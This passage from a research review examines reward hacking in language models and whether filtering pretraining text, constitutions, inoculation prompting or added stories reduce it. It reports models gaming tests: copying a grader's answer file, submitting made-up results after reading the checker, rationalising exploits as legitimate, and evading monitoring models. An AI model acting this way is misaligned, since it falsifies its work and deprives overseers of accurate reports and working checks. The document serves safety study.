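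If that is right, filtering could limit the wider damage even if it didn't stop the hacking. But the three teams also used different models and tasks. Khalifa and colleagues' results suggest that learning one trick can lead a model to use others. After Qwen2.5-7B learned to disable the test in arithmetic puzzles, it began to write expected answers into its solutions to ordinary programming problems. Of Qwen's solutions that passed the visible tests, a monitoring model judged 38% to be hacks, up from 3%.

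### Can a rule against gaming stop it?

A developer who can't keep a model from learning about reward hacking could instead train it not to hack. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS 20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. They trained it on synthetic documents about the rules, then on example answers, and then with RL in which another model judged whether each answer followed the constitution. They then ran RL on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's exploitable coding tasks.

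The researchers measured hacking with programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so an honest solution fails. On one set of problems, the hacking rate of the ordinary GPT-OSS 20b rose from 3% to 38% after the exploitable RL. The models trained on the constitution learned to hack too. Devoting about a quarter of each RL step to questions graded against the constitution didn't reduce the hacking, although those questions were single conversations and the hacking tasks took many steps.

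The rule had more effect on tasks other than coding. After the same RL, the constitution-trained models still hacked about half as often as the ordinary model on short writing tasks with easily exploited grading, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases.

This experiment did almost the reverse of filtering by giving the models extra text about gaming evaluations, all of it disapproving. It shows that learning to disapprove of hacking doesn't reliably stop a model from learning to hack in RL, but not how quickly a model with no idea of gaming would learn to do it. The researchers also used a single, fairly small model, and every coding task in their RL was exploitable, which gave the model more opportunities to hack than an ordinary mixture of tasks would.

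### What the task itself gives away

A task can reveal how its grader works, and filtering pretraining data doesn't change that. Khalifa and colleagues showed their models the file that contained the test. In *Steering RL Training*, the prompt revealed only the name of the test function, which was enough for the model to discover the loophole. A model with no knowledge of reward hacking could use what it reads about a grader, just as EleutherAI's filtered biology models could use an abstract placed in the prompt.

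The task instructions in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* don't include how the system evaluates the work, but the models can look through the task's files. OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large log. It listed the task folder's contents, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the program that checked submissions, worked out that the program never opened the prediction model, and submitted made-up results. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

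It is normal for a programmer to read a checking program to see what format it accepts. R1-Zero could have reached its hack in the same way, without classifying it as cheating. The model's reasoning included an explicit justification for about 72% of the hacks in the benchmark, and many of these justifications described the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

A model can also find a hack through trial and error within a single session. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played a series of exploitable games and could remember the earlier ones. Two didn't hack in this set-up. The other three often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found the hack, but after a model first hacked, it almost always hacked again. The models weren't trained between games. If sessions like this happened during RL, a model could investigate the environment before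 choosing what to do, so it could be much more likely to hack than if it guessed blindly.

Developers can lower this chance by changing the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple measures such as keeping the grader's files out of the model's reach cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (about 88%), and the models completed as many tasks as before.

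## What has removing text about AI done to models, and what does it cost?

To test for self-fulfilling misalignment, Tice and colleagues pretrained a model without most text about AI. This is the nearest thing to a model pretrained without text about reward hacking. Their blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the midtraining documents. They replaced these with repeats of other documents, so the filtered model was trained on as much text as the unfiltered one.

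They then had each model choose between two actions in 4,174 situations. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developer's specification or to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the situations, basing 2,671 on articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 on a textbook.

For comparison, the researchers trained other models with added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AIs face situations like those in the article questions and behave well or badly. They wrote no such documents for the textbook questions. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

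| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, with misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, with well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, with well-behaved AI added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

In the last column, a prompt also told the models that they were helpful, honest and harmless.

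Filtering clearly helped, but adding documents about well-behaved AI helped far more. Doing both helped slightly more than that, though Tice and colleagues judge the extra gain too small to justify the work of filtering and the risk of losing useful text.

Surprisingly, the model trained with added text about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that reading about bad behaviour early may make it easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found with toxic text. But when the documents were added only in midtraining, the model still made misaligned choices 42% of the time after post-training.

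### Which AI text did the blocklist keep?

Any one of 221 blocklist terms was enough to remove a document, including "OpenAI", "HAL 9000", "LLM", "transformer" and "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Another 128 terms, such as "AI" and "robot", led to removal only if the document also contained one of 336 other terms, such as "deceives", "dangerous" or "goals". The filter could therefore keep an article about a robot that sorts parcels but would remove a report on a robot football match that mentioned goals.

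The blocklist has no category for reward hacking. The filter would remove an account of the boat that circled for points if it named OpenAI, which publicised the case, but might keep one that said only that a computer player had found a way to collect points for ever. It would also keep most writing about pay schemes, school tests and speedruns. The filter therefore removed much of what a model could read about its own kind of training, but little of what it could read about people gaming a measure.

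Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents and designed the list to catch all 230 examples among them of misaligned AI or similar conflicts between humans and other minds. Most of the documents came from AI safety websites or contained science-fiction terms. Like the test of EleutherAI's biology blocklist, this is therefore weak evidence about whether the list catches accounts written in ordinary words. All the models went through the same post-training on about two million conversations, which could have taught the filtered model more about AI.

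### Did the filtered model lose the concept?

Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% was only slightly better than guessing. The filtered model scored 31%, so it could evidently still tell many of the aligned options from the misaligned ones. If filtering had just left it ignorant, its score should have moved towards 50%. Part of the gap between the two models may come from the unfiltered model's stronger habit of choosing an answer by its position, which pulls its average towards 50% when the researchers swap the order of the options.

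The questions also explain the ideas they ask about. In one, the model's developers grade its research with metrics it could easily game, and the choice is between optimising for the metrics and doing more useful work that scores worse. A model that had never read about gaming metrics could learn the idea from the question and still choose the useful work.

The scores therefore measure a propensity, and a change in them doesn't show that a concept is gone. To show that, the researchers would have needed to test for the concept directly, for example by checking whether the model matches the circling boat with the factory that makes only enormous nails.

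The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and each came from a single training run. None went through RL, so none could have earned a reward by hacking. Tice and colleagues have released the models, so other researchers could train the filtered and unfiltered ones with RL that has exploitable rewards, without paying about $35,000 per model for new pretraining. The models solve only about a third of the problems on a school mathematics test, so the RL tasks would have to be easy.

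### What happened in a larger model with RL?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested part of this at a larger scale. Researchers midtrained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI. They midtrained a second copy on the same number of documents about misbehaving AI and gave a third copy neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning through supervised training and RL, without safety training.

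The copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In seven conversational tests, the two midtrained copies mostly behaved about equally well, and neither did worse than the copy trained without the extra documents. On one test, the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

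In the last set of tests, the copies did longer tasks, including coding problems they couldn't pass without cheating, such as one that required an impossibly short solution. The three copies' average results on these tests didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more noticeable to a model, which then learns good behaviour more easily in RL.

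The effect of the text faded as the tests became more realistic, which is a reason to expect less from filtering than the questionnaire suggests. But all three copies had already been trained on the ordinary corpus, and a model never trained on text about AI might differ more. The documents were also mostly fiction and reports about an AI's choices, with little to teach a model about cheating on code. Jose and Stastny used documents about reward hacking itself, and those did speed up hacking in RL.

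### Could ignorance make hacking worse?

A commenter called Jozdien, apparently Arun Jose of Jose and Stastny, raised the main objection to filtering in the online discussion of Tice and colleagues' results. He guessed that a model trained without text about reward hacking would hack less often at first, but would still find some hacks in RL. He expected those hacks to make it more misaligned than a model that understood what it was doing, and he expected it to correct itself less.

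Among other things, the model would not learn that reward hacking can be fairly innocent. Developers find it hard to build tests without flaws, and a model that uses a flaw during training isn't necessarily committing sabotage. Jose argued that a filter on text about AI would remove most of the information about whether people consider an AI's actions good or bad.

A member of Tice's team replied that they didn't expect to recommend filtering out text about AI. They thought the most important side effect would be that models understood AI far less well, which could harm automated alignment research and the advice models give to policymakers and the public. They favoured adding positive documents, perhaps including tens of thousands of examples in which an AI learns to reward hack under a badly specified reward but remains good. Jose was much more supportive of that approach.

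Why would a model conclude anything about itself from a hack? *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* (May 2026) offers an explanation based on characters, or personas. Pretraining teaches a model about many kinds of AI, and post-training is like evidence about which of them it is. A model that has learned to act as a good AI then hacks a test. Good AIs in its training text don't do that, so acting as an evil one becomes more likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

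P(evil | hack) = P(evil) × P(hack | evil) / P(hack)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before RL a model gives 90% probability to being an ordinary good AI, 9% to being an evil one, and 1% to being an AI that hacks flawed tests but is otherwise good. The ordinary good AI hacks in 0.1% of attempts, and the other two in 50%. Here is how different changes would affect the model's first hack:

| Change | Chance of a hack per attempt | Probability of the evil AI after one hack |
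|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 88% |
| Filter out most text about good AIs that hack | 4.6% | 97% |
| Filter out most text about evil AIs | 1.0% | 43% |
| Filter out most text about both | 0.6% | 75% |
| Add stories about good AIs that hack | 9.1% | 50% |
| Ask for the hack in the prompt | 50% | 9% |

In the first three changes, "most" means the character's probability falls to a tenth of its original value. The added stories raise the probability of the good AI that hacks from 1% to 9%. The prompt makes the ordinary good AI as willing to hack as the others.

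In this example, Jose's objection holds for a filter that removes forgiving accounts of reward hacking and leaves accounts of evil AIs. A filter that removes the accounts of evil AIs does better on both counts. Filtering out reward hacking as a topic would probably remove some of each, since a document that mentions it can describe either character. A real model may not update this way, so the example shows only that a filter could help or hurt.

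Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and all of them became broadly misaligned. The filtered model was neither consistently better nor consistently worse than the others. It evidently could become misaligned without having seen much text about evil AIs, perhaps because the corpus still described plenty of bad people. This slightly weakens both Jose's objection and the hope that filtering would contain the damage, but the evidence is indirect because the models were trained on bad advice rather than reward hacking.

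Jose and Stastny later found that supplying favourable context doesn't always help. After learning to hack, models trained on text saying that hacking was acceptable scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, depending on the run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on such text. In another experiment, documents did link reward hacking to an approach to ethics that judges actions by their consequences. The researchers suggest that such documents can create a new association but don't easily override the one between hacking and misconduct that pretraining presumably created.

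If so, there might be another argument for filtering. A developer could first remove the text that associates hacking with evil AIs, then add documents that give hacking a more harmless meaning. The new documents wouldn't have to override the old association. Nobody appears to have tried this combination.

### Why inoculation prompting needs the concept

Developers can also supply the context alongside the hack itself. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the prompts used in supervised training. For example, if the example answers contained code that worked only on the given tests, they added a request for such code. Training was then less likely to teach the model to write it without being asked. In four settings, this method reduced the unwanted behaviour after training, while the model still learned most of what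 the developers wanted it to learn.

In RL, the prompt permits hacks that the model produces itself. Jose and Stastny told some models that their only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These models also learned to hack, but they scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never hacked. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the method in the models they tried, so the benefit may depend on the model or the tasks.

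O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, explain that the method works by evoking associations the model already has. A prompt irrelevant to the behaviour doesn't work. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training gave better protection when used in training. A prompt can't bring out much of that behaviour if the model doesn't understand it.

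Inoculation might still be possible after filtering out text about reward hacking. A model that has never seen the phrase wouldn't understand "Reward hacking is acceptable here", but a developer could probably describe a hack it expects, with an instruction such as "Write code that passes these tests, even if it fails on other inputs." Understanding that instruction only requires knowing about programming. It would be harder to write a general permission that covers hacks nobody has thought of, and a model with the general concept would have an advantage there.

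O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether a developer could teach the associations later. They invented a token for a "quarantine" mode and midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs misbehave in this mode but behave well outside it. They then trained the model to give risky advice, with prompts indicating that it was in this mode. Outside the mode, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that wasn't midtrained on the documents. On broader tests, the misalignment rates were 17% and 41%, respectively.

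So documents near the end of pretraining can give a model some of the context that a prompt needs. But ordinary inoculation prompting worked better on the risky advice and about as well on the broader tests. The mode was also not fully contained, since the rates rose to 51% and 37% when the prompt mentioned "quarantine mode" in ordinary words without the new token. The documents had no reliable effect on a 30-billion-parameter model, and beyond a certain point, using more of them made the results worse. A developer who filters out reward hacking can't assume that it will be easy to reintroduce the concept with a better framing.

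### Stories about good AIs that reward hack

*Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* suggests almost the reverse of filtering, which is to add synthetic stories to pretraining about AIs that exploit flawed rewards in training but are otherwise good. The stories would make this kind of character more familiar, so a model that hacked could resemble it instead of an evil AI. The author, whom a reply addresses as Elliott, calls this inoculation pretraining.

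One reason for wanting it is that inoculation prompts during training aren't always enough. According to the proposal, Anthropic's models in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study still became somewhat misaligned and hacked when in use, despite being trained with these prompts. *Steering RL Training* also found hacking in use after such training.

The idea is a form of spillway design, a term from Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*. A dam's spillway carries excess water along a safe route. Similarly, developers would try to make a harmless desire for reward the most likely result of reward hacking, so that hacking doesn't lead to a long-term desire for power. Redwood Research regards this as compatible with inoculation prompting.

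Elliott lists several risks. The stories could make reward hacking more noticeable to the model, so that it hacks earlier and more often in RL. That might make the model less capable, and the model might learn to game tasks by reflex and keep doing so once deployed. The stories' effects might also fade in situations unlike those they describe, as the effects of OpenAI's documents did.

One reader asked whether a good AI that hacks might be more likely to start scheming than a good AI trained to resist hacking and report it in others. Elliott answered that developers would still train models to resist and report hacking, and that the stories were a fallback in case this failed. He also thought models would probably find hacks with or without the stories. If he is right, filtering would remove the fallback and do little to prevent hacking. But adding the stories would be a mistake if a strict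 filter could keep hacks from appearing in RL.

Jose and Stastny's results suggest the proposal could backfire, since their documents also presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour and left the models more misaligned. However, they trained a finished model on the documents and used far less text than pretraining does, so including stories throughout pretraining might work better. A member of Tice's team replied to Elliott that a similar project had produced modestly positive results but wasn't ready for use in commercial models.

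### What would a filtered model do badly?

Tice and colleagues' filter hardly affected the model's general ability. The filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests, and the unfiltered one 49%. But none of these tests measures what a model knows about AI. A model that has read almost nothing containing the words "LLM" or "transformer" would be a poor assistant in machine-learning research. Tice and colleagues say their blocklist is probably unsuitable for commercial use.

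A filter aimed only at reward hacking would keep most machine-learning papers, but the model would do worse at more specific jobs, such as checking another model's work. Suppose a submission ends the program before its tests run, and the grader records a pass. A reviewer model trained on text about programming but not about reward hacking could detect that the tests never ran. It might report this as an ordinary bug and recommend a fix, when the developer needs to know that RL has been rewarding this behavior and that thousands of other submissions may do the same.

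The developer could reduce this drawback in three ways. It could describe reward hacking in the reviewer's prompt, which should work for known hacks, but a short description may not prepare a model for unfamiliar ones. It could train a separate, unfiltered model for reviewing and research, which would require a second pretraining run. Or it could train the filtered model on the missing text after RL, though the model would then start any later round of RL already knowing what the filter had removed.

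A model that doesn't recognise its own hack also can't report it. It might describe the exploit as finishing the task, rather than writing "let's cheat", as GPT-OSS did.

Another participant in the discussion of Tice and colleagues' results worried about losing a different warning. At present, a model that learns to hack may start to misbehave in many obvious ways, which alerts developers to a problem in training. If filtering made the model expect very strongly that AIs are good, learning to hack might produce a narrower fault that nobody notices. Losing this warning matters only if developers catch the obvious misbehaviour before it does harm, and it would matter much less if they also looked for hacks directly.

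### The case for a narrower filter

Tice and colleagues still think filtering is useful for some text, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model detect monitoring. They suggest combining the removal of only especially harmful material with adding positive documents and putting existing accounts of misaligned AI into a better context.

For reward hacking, the best candidates for removal are probably working instructions for exploits in the developer's own training environments. A model needs few of these instructions to do research, and a reviewer can get them in a prompt. The developer knows what to look for because it wrote the environments. General explanations of why rewards fail, and how people detect and fix the problem, have more uses and are harder to remove.

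Fiction about AIs that hack and then turn on people is a harder case. Removing it might weaken the association between hacking and evil, as in the example with Bayes' rule. But a classifier would have to judge both whether a text mentions hacking and what it implies about hacking, and a sober report of a real incident may describe the same events as a story about a villain.

Keeping the explanations and adding rules against hacking has side effects too. The constitution that Khursheed and colleagues taught their models also forbade harming people. In a separate run that rewarded answers to disguised harmful requests, 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules didn't apply (for example, that a shiv is "just a small weapon"), compared with 34% of the ordinary model's. When the researchers rewarded hacks in coding tasks, monitoring models caught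 a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' hacks than of the ordinary model's.
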